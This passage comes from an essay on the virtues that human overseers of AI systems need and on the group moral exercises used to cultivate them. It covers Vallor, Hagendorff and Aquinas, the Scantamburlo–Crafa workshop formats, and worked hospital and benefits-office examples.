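She then proposes twelve "technomoral" virtues as a starting point, expecting the list to change with technology. In *AI virtues* (2020), the German AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff started with surveys of AI ethics guidelines and asked which character trait would make people likely to satisfy each principle. He found that four "basic" virtues covered all the principles. He added two "second-order" virtues that help people live up to the basic ones when bias, stress, money or colleagues make that difficult. The table's matches between his list and Vallor's are approximate.

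| Hagendorff's virtue | What it leads people to do | Closest virtues in Vallor's list |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Avoid prejudice, and use AI only where it is fair to do so | Justice |
| Honesty | Disclose where data came from and admit mistakes | Honesty, humility |
| Responsibility | Feel accountable for what the technology does | Justice, under which Vallor includes responsibility |
| Care | Sense other people's needs and want to meet them | Care, empathy |
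| Prudence (practical wisdom) | Recognise biases and pressures in their own behaviour | Technomoral wisdom, perspective |
| Fortitude | Keep to their ideals under pressure | Courage |

Self-control, civility, flexibility and magnanimity (greatness of spirit) are among Vallor's twelve virtues but have no counterpart on Hagendorff's list. The absence of self-control matters most here, because Sterz and colleagues make self-control a condition of effective oversight. Hagendorff's idea of prudence is also narrower than Aristotle's. In a later summary, *A Virtue-Based Framework to Support Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022), he explains it as a high degree of self-understanding.

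Hagendorff's list is easier to use, but it covers every principle partly because its categories are so broad. Care alone covers safety, privacy, sustainability, peace and freedom. Hagendorff also writes that a just or honest person will "automatically" be inclined to produce fair or explainable technology. An honest engineer may have that inclination but still can't explain a model that nobody understands. Vallor's list, by contrast, is untidy. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that an Aristotelian might regard flexibility and perspective as features of every virtue rather than as separate virtues.

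Neither list comes from studies of people overseeing AI systems, so a hospital can't use either to decide which trait to work on first. Attentiveness, responsibility and practical wisdom are the best candidates, because each corresponds to a recognisable way overseers go wrong.

### Attentiveness

The French philosopher Simone Weil thought of attention as a kind of waiting, in which a person suspends their own thoughts and stays open to what is in front of them. In an essay on school studies, she argued that a pupil who makes a real effort at a geometry problem strengthens their attention even if they never solve it, and can later draw on that attention in prayer or with someone who is suffering. Moral exercises depend on a similar transfer, from listening to a colleague's note to reading a patient's history. Weil believed in the transfer as a matter of religious conviction, but anyone who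 wants to rely on it in a hospital needs evidence that it happens.

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch took the idea of attention from Weil and identified the ego as the obstacle to it: "In the moral life the enemy is the fat relentless ego" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Her best-known example is a woman who considers her son's wife vulgar and noisy. The woman wonders whether she is being snobbish and jealous, looks again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and refreshing. Her outward behaviour has been perfect all along, so only her perception changes.

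A doctor's ego might show up as a wish to get through the list or a fear of looking foolish for questioning a machine that has been right all month. But an unselfish view can also be inaccurate, since a doctor who is fond of a patient may be too quick to doubt bad news.

Joan Tronto, an American political theorist, makes attentiveness, or recognising that someone has a need, the first of four elements of good care. The others are taking responsibility for the need, having the competence to meet it, and responding to how the person receives the care. Because competence is one of the four, good intentions don't excuse bad care. This is hard to reconcile with the decision by Scantamburlo and colleagues to train moral dispositions and leave technical skill to others. If Tronto is right, a kind doctor who can't interpret an AI system's output is not yet caring well for the patient.

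Attentiveness could prevent errors that are obvious to anyone who looks. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone reviews the video and sees that the person isn't carrying a weapon, so the mistake goes no further. A reviewer who trusted the flag and barely glanced at the video might have sent armed officers. But attentiveness can't help when events move too fast for people to respond. Wood and Rebera note that no human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading.

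### Responsibility as a disposition

Many people are involved with any AI system, and each can easily feel that someone else is responsible for the result. Hagendorff sees responsibility, understood as a character trait, as a counterweight to this. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz traces the word to Latin roots meaning "to pledge in return", so to be responsible is to answer to other people and to think of those affected as humans, not data points. Schwarz worries that debates about "responsible AI" in war concentrate on legal compliance, when not everything lawful is ethical.

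Crafa and Scantamburlo use a demanding definition of responsibility, which includes being ready to rethink one's goals and even how one defines the problem. A developer who is responsible in this sense asks how to make a diagnostic tool more accurate, but may also ask whether it should deliver bad news to frail patients at all.

This disposition could prevent a common failure to report errors. Suppose a doctor spots an AI system's wrong diagnosis, corrects it and treats the patient properly, but doesn't report the error. The following week another doctor gets the same error and misses it. A doctor who regarded the system's results as their own concern would have reported the first case. But if the supplier ignored the report, the doctor could do nothing about it, because they would lack what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

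Responsibility can also be taken too far. Someone who feels personally answerable for every outcome may override good results for fear of letting a bad one through.

### Practical wisdom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains practical wisdom by comparing a good adult with a well-meaning adolescent. The adolescent often hurts the people they are trying to help, because they don't know how to help or what would be good for those people. A practically wise adult sees which features of a situation matter and which matter most, and has usually learned this from experience.

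The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas divided this work into parts, and Scantamburlo and colleagues use three of his terms:

- **Counsel** is the inquiry that comes before a decision. Aquinas describes it as a conference among several people, so it suits a group exercise.
- **Synesis** is sound judgement in cases that the ordinary rules fit.
- **Gnome** is sound judgement in unusual cases, where following the ordinary rules would defeat their purpose.

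Aquinas added that the main act of practical wisdom is to command, which means putting a judgement into effect. A doctor who reaches the right conclusion but doesn't act on it is not yet practically wise.

Scantamburlo and colleagues imagine a medical team whose rule for unfavourable diagnoses is to tell the patient that an algorithm was involved only if the doctor fully agrees with its assessment. The team deliberates about one vulnerable patient. If the rule serves this patient well, applying it takes *synesis*. If the patient has Alzheimer's disease and the team never considered such patients when it wrote the rule, departing from it may take *gnome*. The team must be able to justify the departure by values its members already share, and if the rule has overlooked a whole group of patients, the team should revise it.

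The safeguard is sensible, but the rule is doubtful because a patient arguably has the most reason to know about the algorithm when the doctor disagrees with it. A team that is good at counsel ought to notice this before it starts looking for exceptions.

Practical wisdom could prevent an overseer from applying a good rule to the wrong case. Suppose doctors at a clinic accept any result above 85%. One doctor realises that a patient's earlier surgery makes the scan unlike those the developers built the system for, and orders another test. Practical wisdom could not prevent mistakes that come from relying on experience after the system has changed. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the last version. A doctor who learned the old version's weaknesses may then check for the wrong errors.

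### Discretion and equal treatment

Practical wisdom is of little use to people who have no discretion. Lorraine Daston's idea of rules as models allows for discretion. One example is the Rule of Benedict, which regulates a monk's food, drink and sleep in detail but lets the abbot adjust it for the sick, the old and the young. Crafa and Scantamburlo stress her point that emulating a model is different from imitating it. A junior doctor who imitates a senior colleague orders the same test, while one who emulates the colleague works out what the test was for and sometimes orders a different one.

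Riikka Koulu complains that oversight has itself become a procedure. This is a fair criticism of a box marked "reviewed by a human", but it is less fair to the EU's two-person check on biometric matches, which is useful because it doesn't depend on one person's judgement being good that day.

Fixed rules also protect people from their overseers. Two patients with the same results shouldn't hear different things because one has a bolder doctor. Discretion would give the racist admissions officer described by Sterz and colleagues more room to discriminate. Patients also know what to expect when a rule is published.

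Whether doctors do better by using their own judgment than by following a rule depends partly on how common exceptions are. Suppose a rule gives the right answer for 980 out of 1,000 patients and the wrong one for 20 exceptions. Doctors who are free to depart from the rule recognise 15 of the exceptions, but wrongly treat 3% of the ordinary patients, about 29 people, as exceptions. They make about 34 errors in total, compared with 20 under the rule. If 200 of the patients were exceptions and the doctors' error rates stayed the same, they would make 74 errors, compared with 200 under the rule.

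So the case for discretion depends on how often the rule fits badly and how well people recognise those cases. The totals also don't measure whether patients are treated equally. If most of the 29 patients belonged to one ethnic group, the hospital would have a serious problem whatever the total was.

Wood and Rebera defend discretion by arguing that people respond to features of a situation that nobody can codify. If these abilities could be codified, they say, someone could and probably would have built them into the machines. This doesn't follow for systems that learn from examples, which can pick up a pattern without developers writing it down, as Wood and Rebera's own account of machine learning makes clear. Human judgement may still add something, but a hospital should find out by comparing results.

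A reasonable compromise is to make the rule the default, let doctors depart from it if they write down why, and count the departures for each group of patients. The hospital should also review a sample of cases in which the doctor followed the rule, so that doctors have to explain following it as well as departing from it.

### Two models of agency

Peris and Scantamburlo, in *Models of Agency in AI Ethics Education* (2025), give a more philosophical reason for keeping people in charge. They contrast two models of action. On the mechanistic model, which is standard in AI, an agent takes in information and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On the volitional model, which they trace to Aristotle and Aquinas, action begins with what a person wants and judges to be good, and people can stop, question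 their goal and choose another.

Peris and Scantamburlo compare the human to an archer and the AI system to an arrow. The archer picks the target but can't control the flight completely, so needs to watch where the arrow goes. The comparison fits a diagnostic tool fairly well, but it fits software agents less well because they make plans and revise them along the way.

The two models also involve different kinds of evaluation. Weak evaluation means judging which option works best, while strong evaluation means judging what a choice expresses about a person's motives and values. Peris and Scantamburlo give the example of someone who jumps into the sea to save a drowning child despite knowing that both of them will probably die. Staying on shore may be better in terms of the likely outcome, but the rescuer acts on what they believe is right.

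In one proposed teaching exercise, students design a program to allocate scarce medical equipment in a pandemic. They first try to save as many patients as possible. They then go through the same cases without that instruction, discuss what they think is right, and compare the two sets of decisions. If the decisions differ, they have to ask why. They may find, for example, that the first program implicitly put a lower value on older patients.

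This is a good way to expose assumptions hidden in a target. But the contrast is too sharp if it suggests that caring about outcomes is mechanical. A doctor who tries to save the most lives may have chosen that goal after long reflection, and can give it up. An overseer who has good motives but makes patients worse off has still failed. Strong evaluation is most useful for deciding what the system should aim at. When an overseer is deciding whether to override a particular result, the likely consequences must count heavily.

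Peris and Scantamburlo explicitly leave aside whether machines could ever be volitional agents. They argue for human oversight on the grounds that people today can hold values of their own and answer for them, while designers set the goals of AI systems.

### Losing the practice

If people acquire judgement by exercising it, a machine that judges for them may stop them from acquiring it. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, calls this moral deskilling and discusses the examples of automated weapons, new media and social robots. She argues that moral skills are prerequisites for practical wisdom, so losing the chance to practise them affects character as well as competence. She also thinks that technology could improve people's moral skills, but that markets and culture do not currently encourage this.

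The argument depends on the kind of practice that disappears. A doctor who no longer decides whether frail patients should have surgery has lost a good deal of moral experience, while one who no longer measures tumours by hand has probably lost little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a related distinction between narrow and broad deskilling. Calculators made people slower at mental arithmetic, which matters little because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models could weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together, and are not yet reliable enough to make up for the loss.

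That last point will carry less weight as models improve, but another concern would remain. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that someone who had an AI deliberate for them, and so never reasoned about their own ends, would be no better off for it. It also points out that the first doctors to use AI are less likely to lose their skills than later generations. Today's senior doctors learned to diagnose without AI. Their students may never have done so, and those students will eventually teach others how to check the AI's work.

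Moral deskilling is plausible, but researchers have not yet shown that it is widespread. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that work on the subject consists mostly of conceptual papers and narrative reviews. It mentions one quasi-experimental classroom study, which had modest results. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* says the technology is too new for anyone to wait for a long-term study, and proposes to test the deskilling claim with philosophical analysis and psychological experiments instead.

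Employers can take some inexpensive precautions anyway. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) recommends interfaces that discourage hasty or default approvals, human participation in high-impact decisions, and systems that don't penalise people for rejecting a suggestion. It also advises organisations to reassess periodically how much their staff rely on AI.

A harder problem is deciding which cases to leave to people. Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a finite resource, which suggests saving it for difficult cases and automating the easy ones. Vallor's worry suggests leaving people easy cases as well, because they may learn to handle the difficult ones by working through many easy ones. A hospital could have trainees diagnose a share of routine patients before seeing the machine's answer. This would take time and probably lead to a few mistakes, depending on how good the machine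 is, but in ten years the hospital would still have doctors who could check the machine's answers.

### Whose virtues?

Traditions disagree about which traits are virtues, though people who write lists of virtues tend to see their own as universal. Aristotle treats undue humility as a defect and proper pride as a virtue. Many Christians and Buddhists would call humility the virtue and pride the defect, and Vallor's list includes both humility and magnanimity. An AI company with staff in Venice, Riyadh and Beijing might reasonably ask whose virtues an exercise should teach.

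The traditions share practices. In the Confucian *Analects*, the disciple Zengzi examines himself daily on whether he has been loyal in his work for others, trustworthy with friends, and faithful in practising what he was taught. Buddhists train attention through meditation, and some Mahayana Buddhists imagine exchanging places with another person, which Vallor suggests as a way to extend moral concern. In Islamic ethics, the eleventh-century philosopher Miskawayh adopted Aristotle's idea of the mean. Al-Ghazali, a later theologian, advised a routine similar to the Stoics', in which believers set conditions for the soul in the morning and call it to account in the evening, as a merchant does with a business partner.

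The traditions differ over the purpose of the practices. Al-Ghazali's believer answers to God. The Confucian becomes good by fulfilling the duties of a child, a friend or an official, and the Buddhist hopes to be free of attachment to the self, which Aristotle wanted to perfect. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the role models of Aristotelians, Confucians and Buddhists would find much to criticise in one another, and agreement on a single global virtue ethic is too remote a goal for now. An essay in Front Porch Republic, an American magazine that favours local community, expresses doubt that global moral education is possible at all. On this view, virtue grows in communities with a shared idea of the good life.

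Virtue ethicists have several replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument that rules of conduct vary between cultures at least as much as virtues do, so rival theories face the same problem. This is true, but it doesn't tell the company what to teach. A bolder reply, associated with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is that cultures disagree more about how to understand the virtues than about the virtues themselves. Everyone faces danger, for instance, so everyone needs some form of courage. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the more modest claim that Vallor's framework can give people a shared vocabulary even if they will not agree on one ethic.

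The modest answer is probably enough for much of oversight. A Muslim, a Confucian and an atheist can all agree that a doctor should read the file, admit doubts and report faults, even if each would give a different reason. But they may disagree about what to tell the patient. In some families, relatives expect to hear a grave diagnosis first and decide how much to pass on, while many doctors think the patient has a right to know. Both sides can appeal to care and honesty. A group exercise could help a ward team understand the disagreement, but the team would still need the law and the patient's wishes to settle it.

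## How is a moral exercise run?

Scantamburlo and her colleagues have described two ways of running a moral exercise. Their 2023 proposal contains three exercises, each for a different kind of moral question. The 2024 pilots used a simpler format, in which participants look for the risks of a single AI application and recommend ways to reduce them.

### One diagnosis, three exercises

Scantamburlo and colleagues number their exercises 1, 2a and 2b. In exercise 1 a team agrees on the values it shares, in 2a it asks whether a proposed action could be a rule for everyone, and in 2b it judges a hard case that strains the rule. This structure comes from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur. Scantamburlo and Grandi explain in *A ‘Little Ethics’ for Algorithmic Decision-Making* that Ricoeur thought an ethical decision starts from the aim of "a good life lived with and for others in just institutions".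 People then test that aim against norms and use practical wisdom to apply it to the situation at hand.

Suppose the doctor with the 90% unfavourable diagnosis belongs to a hospital team that wants to agree on how to handle such results. In the values exercise, each member first thinks alone about what matters in their work, then discusses it with the group. Scantamburlo and colleagues imagine the team settling on loyalty to patients, transparency, truthfulness, scientific accuracy, respect, active listening, attentiveness and benevolence. They contrast this with online platforms that add up people's answers to moral dilemmas. The team is supposed to reach a shared understanding by talking, although some disagreement can remain.

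Hardly anyone would object to the values on that list, which limits how much the list can settle. Truthfulness and benevolence may call for different answers when a frail patient asks the doctor about the result. But the team can appeal to the list later.

In the rule exercise, the team proposes an action for a specific case and asks whether it would still fit the shared values if everyone in that position did the same. This is a version of Immanuel Kant's test for moral principles. The doctor might first propose telling the patient the truth. Someone then suggests adding that the diagnosis came from an AI tool. After more discussion, the team in the paper's example arrives at the earlier rule of mentioning the algorithm only if the doctor fully agrees with it.

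If the team applied its own test strictly, it would probably drop that rule. Patients would hear about the system only when the doctor agreed with it, so they would come to think the two always agreed. That would mislead them, and the team has listed truthfulness among its values. A better rule might be to tell every patient that the hospital uses the system, and to tell them when the doctor disagrees with it.

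Scantamburlo and colleagues accept that two groups could start from the same case and reach different rules. They think no single set of rules is correct in general, and that the purpose of the exercise is for people to work the question out together. This is fine for training, but in a working hospital a patient who moved between two wards might face two different policies on disclosure, so someone would have to choose one.

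In the hard-case exercise, the team tests the rule on a vulnerable patient with Alzheimer's disease. Suppose she forgets the bad news each time she is told, and later hears it again as if for the first time. The team might tell her daughter, who makes medical decisions for her, that the doctor and the system disagree, and tell the patient only that the doctors are doing more tests. This departs from the rule, so the team has to justify it with a value on its list. It could appeal to benevolence, and it has not told the patient anything false.

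The requirement to justify exceptions is useful but fairly weak, because a resourceful team with eight values to choose from could find a respectable reason for almost any exception it wanted.

These exercises can also lead people to decide against using a system. Scantamburlo and Grandi imagine an ethics committee reviewing an algorithm that grades students, based on the one the UK introduced in 2020 during the pandemic. The committee first asks what grading is for and whether the algorithm serves that purpose. It then considers rules such as fairness, and whether automatic grading offends students' dignity by taking their teachers out of the assessment. The UK algorithm was based on the assumption that a school tends to get the same kinds of students every year, so it could miss an exceptional student at a weak school. Finally, the committee considers the circumstances, and might accept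 the algorithm in an emergency but exclude schools with too few students to assess.

### The format used in 2024

For the pilots, Crafa and Scantamburlo designed a single activity and adapted it to each group. They agreed on a case with a contact at the host organisation beforehand. The full version, which they ran only at the company, goes as follows:

1. The moderators explain the purpose and briefly describe an AI application. They ask participants to rely on professional experience and personal judgement more than technical skill, so that people from different departments can contribute.
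2. Participants write private notes about the application and the values at stake. This gives everyone a view of their own before they hear anyone else's.
3. Each participant lists possible risks and chooses the one that seems most critical, then does the same with recommendations. They choose one instead of summarising them all because Crafa and Scantamburlo think of each contribution as a piece of a mosaic, which nobody has to complete alone.
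4. In the reading round, participants sit in a circle and take turns to read their notes aloud without comment, while the others write them down as faithfully as they can. People often plan a reply while someone else is talking, and having to write makes that harder.
5. Each participant chooses a recommendation that someone else made and reads it aloud, again without comment. The group can then hear which ideas impressed other people.
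6. Everyone enters two recommendations on a polling website, their own and the one they borrowed, so that the whole group can see them together.
7. Participants form small groups. Each person first works alone, picking the two recommendations that recur most and one isolated recommendation that they did not propose themselves. The group then shortlists the two with the most agreement and writes an additional one, which can merge similar ideas or take up an unusual one.
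8. The groups share their shortlists, and a simple count of overlapping proposals produces a ranking.

Participants get about 8 to 10 minutes for each piece of writing and space for about 500 to 800 characters, or roughly 85 to 130 words. Crafa and Scantamburlo set these limits to keep the reading rounds short and to stop people polishing their notes or trying to cover everything.

The ban on comments is the feature participants are most likely to find strange. In his instructions for the parent method in *Ascoltare, condividere, orientarsi* ("Listening, sharing, finding direction"), Grandi (2022) says that the ban gives everyone a fair share of the time. He also considers it an exercise in trust, in which readers trust the others to understand them without explanations and listeners take in the content without judging the person. In a later outline in *Le sfide della partecipazione* ("The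 challenges of participation"), Grandi (2023) calls this "non-dialectical" listening and presents the circle as a way to reduce inequalities between participants.

Nobody has to read aloud. A participant can say "we can go on", and their turn becomes a few moments of silence in which the others can finish their notes. Grandi advises moderators to write the notes down too, and to call on the next person once they have finished writing themselves, which sets a reasonable pace. Moderators should also explain one step at a time, and warn people at the beginning, with a smile, that they will have to interrupt anyone who starts to explain what they wrote.

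Under this rule, listeners can't ask what a reader meant, so a group could easily think it agrees more than it does. At the company, participants agreed strongly that a multidisciplinary committee should monitor the quality of the AI assistant they were discussing, but they had different ideas of what affected quality, from the data to the way the company handled feedback. A longer version of the parent method deals with this problem. *Ascoltare, condividere, orientarsi. Schede annotate* (Grandi, 2022) provides worksheets in which people working on recommendations in small groups have a round of questions and a round of answers before they discuss anything freely. Teams that use the 2024 format would do well to add both rounds.

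### Twelve people and a benefits system

An invented example shows how the choosing and counting work. Twelve staff at a regional office supervise a system that handles housing benefit claims. The system recommends paying or refusing each claim, and one of the staff reviews the recommendation. If a claimant doesn't answer a letter within 14 days, the system closes the claim and no reviewer ever sees it.

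One of the twelve, Nadia, used to work with hospital patients. She writes: "Some people who miss the deadline are in hospital, so phone them before closing the claim." Nobody else makes this recommendation. After the reading rounds, the polling website shows 24 entries, which fall into four groups:

| Recommendation | Own | Borrowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write refusal letters in plain language | 5 | 6 | 11 |
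| Have a second person check every refusal | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Compare error rates for different groups of claimants | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Phone people before closing their claims | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The table is tidier than what staff would see on the screen, which is 24 differently worded sentences. Someone would have to decide which meant the same thing. Crafa and Scantamburlo noticed this overlap in meaning in the pilots, and some participants at the research workshop weren't sure whether to report how often a theme came up or how they interpreted it.

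Nobody adopts Nadia's recommendation. Her colleagues see only the claims that reach their screens, a worrying blind spot that leaves them with no experience of the problem.

The moderator now divides the staff into three tables of four. The company worksheet specified groups of three, but Grandi's worksheets use four. Nadia can't pick her own recommendation as the isolated one, so she needs at least one of her eleven colleagues to pick it. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. If each has a 5% chance, it falls to 43%. People who share a blind spot don't choose independently, so the true figure could be lower. Nadia can still argue for her idea when her table starts talking, if she is willing.

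Suppose one colleague at another table does pick Nadia's note. All three tables shortlist plain letters and second checks, which account for six of the nine proposals. Nadia's table chooses comparing error rates as its third proposal. Another table combines the two popular ideas and proposes that the second person check the letter as well as the decision. The colleague who picked Nadia's note persuades the remaining table to adopt it. In the final ranking, plain letters and second checks come first with three mentions each, followed by the other three proposals with one mention each.

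Nadia's concern is still on the list, but only in joint third place. If the office manager acts on the top two proposals and sets the rest aside, the system will keep closing the claims of people in hospital.

The concern would have been more likely to be overlooked in the 90-minute version of the exercise, which leaves out the small groups and ends with participants naming keywords for the two recommendations that came up most often. Some people at the research workshop worried that marginal voices might get lost, and Crafa and Scantamburlo think this was partly because they had cut the last phase.

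Grandi's annotated worksheets protect isolated concerns better than the 2024 format does. Each table chooses two or three priorities, one of which must come from the isolated or minority voices. In the 2024 format, a table can use its additional recommendation for an isolated concern, but it can also use it to merge two popular ones. Nadia's concern could still drop out in the next step of Grandi's procedure, when the whole group narrows the list to at most three priorities on which its attention has converged.

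The ranking measures how many people noticed or liked an idea, but the office also needs to know how much harm a problem does. It could keep isolated concerns on a separate list and assign someone to look into each one. In this case, a member of staff could spend an afternoon phoning the claimants from fifty recently closed claims to find out how many had been ill.

One workshop participant suggested that the exercise might be too complicated for fairly simple issues, and that adding up people's preferences could be enough. The example partly supports this, since a show of hands would have put the same two proposals at the top in ten minutes. The longer procedure is worth the time only if the office does something about the other proposals or values the practice in listening for its own sake.

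### Choosing the case, the tools and the time

The company pilot used a real case, an AI assistant for searching the company's internal documents. Eleven managers were testing it, and some of the people building it took part in the exercise. The research workshop used a fictional university with an AI tutor. Crafa and Scantamburlo noticed that the researchers often wrote stock phrases from AI ethics, such as "human in the loop", and suspect that the case seemed theoretical to them. They may be right, but researchers in the field use those phrases every day, and the participants had very little time to write their private notes.

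In the remaining pilot, students discussed a tutoring chatbot from a student's point of view, and many wrote in the first person. This suggests that a case need not be a system already in use, as long as participants can imagine having to live with the result. Crafa and Scantamburlo acknowledge that such a case is harder to find for people who share little experience or are meeting only once.

A disadvantage of real cases is that some participants may badly want the system to succeed. One person at the company wrote that there was a great desire to prove the assistant useful, and that this expectation sometimes "prevents one from thinking about risks or alternatives". The task can also narrow people's thinking. One participant had hoped to question how the company did business but found that the exercise was about a tool. Another used the exercise to challenge the project, and recommended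 building a reliable source of data instead of a powerful AI system. Participants may be more likely to raise such challenges if the worksheet includes a direct question about whether the organisation should use the system at all.

The organisers should be honest about which decisions are still open. In Grandi's 2023 outline, the first task is to decide whether a meeting is for listening, comparing views or discernment. If the benefits office has already signed a five-year contract for its system, staff should know that before they discuss whether to have one.

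Crafa and Scantamburlo argue that handwriting makes people listen more deliberately and keeps them away from distracting devices. They add that no participant asked to go digital, but this is weak evidence because few people object to the materials in a workshop they are enjoying. One participant found the loose sheets hard to manage and suggested folders. The Trieste organisers, who collected contributions from 1,200 people, found that a purpose-built web app made the work easier and kept the wording accurate. A sensible approach is for participants to write by hand while they listen and for the results to be collected digitally, as in the company pilot. People who can't write easily by hand will need another way to take part.

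Handwriting is probably also one reason why many participants in the pilots reduced what others read to keywords or a summary, when they were supposed to write it down as faithfully as possible. Some shortening was unavoidable. If people write 20 words a minute by hand, copying a note of 500 characters would take more than four minutes, and copying eleven such notes would take over three-quarters of an hour. In the worksheets for educators in *Riflessività & condivisione* (Grandi, 2022), the round in which people record every contribution lasts 15 minutes. With twelve people, that leaves 75 seconds for each, or about 25 words at that speed.

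The limit of 500 to 800 characters therefore suits private notes but is much too high for anything that others have to copy. The moderator could ask for a one-sentence recommendation, like Nadia's. Otherwise listeners will go on paraphrasing, and unfamiliar ideas are probably the easiest to distort, because listeners may turn them into something they have heard before.

Short sentences would also make it easier to work across languages. At the company, the moderators gave instructions in Italian and English and invited people to write in whichever they preferred before translating into English. Everyone was proficient in English, but people tended to switch to Italian for personal views. In the student group, shy participants often read quickly or quietly, especially those who weren't native English speakers. The moderators slowed the round down or asked them to repeat themselves. It would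 be kinder to let people read in their own language and have someone translate one sentence, or to let the moderator read for anyone who prefers it.

Time was short in all three pilots. The two groups with 90 minutes had to skip the last phase, and even participants in the four-hour version wanted longer for group discussion. The steps with a stated duration in Grandi's annotated worksheets add up to three hours, not counting the reading rounds. An organisation that can't spare half a day could hold two meetings a week apart, with the reading rounds in the first and the small groups in the second. Someone at the benefits office could use the week between to find out what happened to the closed claims.

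The beginning may also need extra time. One person at the company found it the hardest part because they weren't sure how to shape their thoughts, and the students took a while to understand that they had to wait for everyone to finish writing. Grandi has participants rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 7. A moderator could use those ratings to see where people got lost.

Crafa and Scantamburlo moderated all the pilots themselves, so we don't know how well the exercise works when other people moderate it. They consider it important to train moderators. The facilitators at Trieste managed after a briefing of about an hour, but they only had to lead people through fixed steps. A moderator in a workplace also has to design the worksheet and notice when a participant is too uncomfortable to speak. At the benefits office, the moderator should not be the person who bought the system.

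### Managers in the room

The group at the company included managers and people who worked under them. Afterwards, some participants said informally that the reading rounds had put everyone on an equal footing, while others were concerned that people in senior roles were there. Crafa and Scantamburlo call this a sensitive issue that organisations have to judge case by case. They think the exercise can strengthen working relationships "under safe conditions", but don't say what those conditions are.

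Reading in turn gives people equal time, but some still have more to lose by speaking. Suppose the team leader at the benefits office has set a target of sixty reviews a day, and a reviewer called Omar believes nobody can check refusals properly at that speed. Nobody will write his name beside his recommendation, but everyone, including the team leader, will hear him read it. Omar could use his right to pass, but he is more likely to write something harmless about clearer priorities.

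The ranking contains only what people were willing to read aloud, so a list without complaints about the target could mean that staff are happy with the target or that they are afraid to mention it. An office that took the list as evidence of a healthy workplace might be badly wrong.

Each of the obvious remedies has a drawback:

- The moderator can collect the notes, shuffle them and read them out. One participant at the company suggested making the answers anonymous. But people would lose the experience of being heard in their own voice, and in a team of twelve they might guess who wrote what.
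- The manager can stay away. Omar would then speak more freely, but the person who can change the target would hear about it second-hand.
- The manager can take part and read last. This prevents people from copying the manager's opinion, but does nothing about their fear of the manager's reaction.

In this office, it would probably work best for the staff to do the private notes and reading rounds without the team leader. The leader would then join them to hear the proposals and would have to answer each one in writing by a fixed date. As in the pilots, the worksheets should stay anonymous and staff should be free to keep theirs. Where managers and staff already argue openly, none of this may be necessary.

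### If the group agrees on something bad

When participants worried about moral correctness, Crafa and Scantamburlo answered that the exercise offers a good process, not a test of the result. This is reasonable for many decisions. The benefits office could phone people before closing their claims, send a second letter or extend the deadline to a month. Nobody can prove that any one of these is right, but staff who have listened to Nadia will probably choose more sensibly than staff who haven't.

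But suppose the office has recently discovered three cases of fraud, all by people born abroad. Seven of the twelve staff recommend extra checks on every claimant born abroad, and several others borrow the idea. All three tables shortlist the proposal, and it comes top. The exercise has been run well, with everyone taking a turn and listening carefully, but the result is discriminatory. Thousands of honest people would wait longer for help with their rent because three others committed fraud.

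The 2024 procedure's only protection against this is the attention it gives to isolated voices. A table might take up an objection raised by a single member of staff, but the procedure offers no protection if nobody objects.

The rule exercise of 2023 would do better. Staff would have to ask whether they could accept a rule that when a few members of a group commit fraud, officials should treat the whole group with suspicion. If a few benefits officers had ever taken bribes, the rule would apply to the staff themselves, and many of them would see the problem. But they could also describe their proposal as checking claims that resemble past cases of fraud. That sounds harmless, and they might accept it as a rule for everyone. Critics of Kant have long pointed out that the result of his test depends on how people describe what they are doing.

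The hard-case exercise also offers little protection when the team's shared values are at fault, because it allows exceptions that the team can justify by those values.

A result by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet helps explain when group judgement is reliable. Suppose eleven people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and each person independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, so the group does worse than a single member would. Private notes are useful because they keep people's first judgements independent. Listening to one another can then improve those judgements if someone in the room knows better, but otherwise it may only make the group more confident.

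Crafa and Scantamburlo also draw on discourse ethics, a theory that calls for discussion among everyone whom a decision affects, but the format doesn't guarantee that this discussion happens. The benefits office has left out the claimants. A claimant born abroad could read out what a six-week delay does to a family already behind with the rent, and some of the staff would probably change their minds. But it is a lot to ask one or two claimants to sit in a circle with the officials who decide on their income and tell those officials that they are being unfair.

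The group's conclusion has no authority over people who weren't there, even if the process was good. The office should treat the ranking as advice, compare it with its own figures on fraud and error, and have someone outside the group check whether the proposals are lawful. If a lawyer who missed the session rejected the extra checks as unlawful, the staff's unanimity would be no reason to overrule the lawyer.

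## What other exercises have been used with people who build or run AI?

People have also tried other structured discussions for this purpose. Researchers in the Netherlands have held a Socratic Dialogue with staff at a bank, and Google has run "moral imagination" workshops for its engineering teams. Moral case deliberation, a related method used in health care, has a longer record of evaluation.

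### A frozen bank account

The Socratic Dialogue is named after Socrates, whose questions often led people to realise how little they knew. In the twentieth century, Leonard Nelson and later Gustav Heckmann turned his questioning into a group method that aimed at reasoned consensus. Jos Kessels and other Dutch practitioners then changed the aim, so that a group asks what a good response would be in one particular situation, and its members may still disagree at the end.

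Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe (2025), in *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, tried this version at a Dutch bank, in the department that monitors transactions for signs of fraud and terrorism. Four data scientists, two legal specialists and a compliance and ethics expert volunteered. An outside professional led the session, which lasted about two and a half hours and had five phases.

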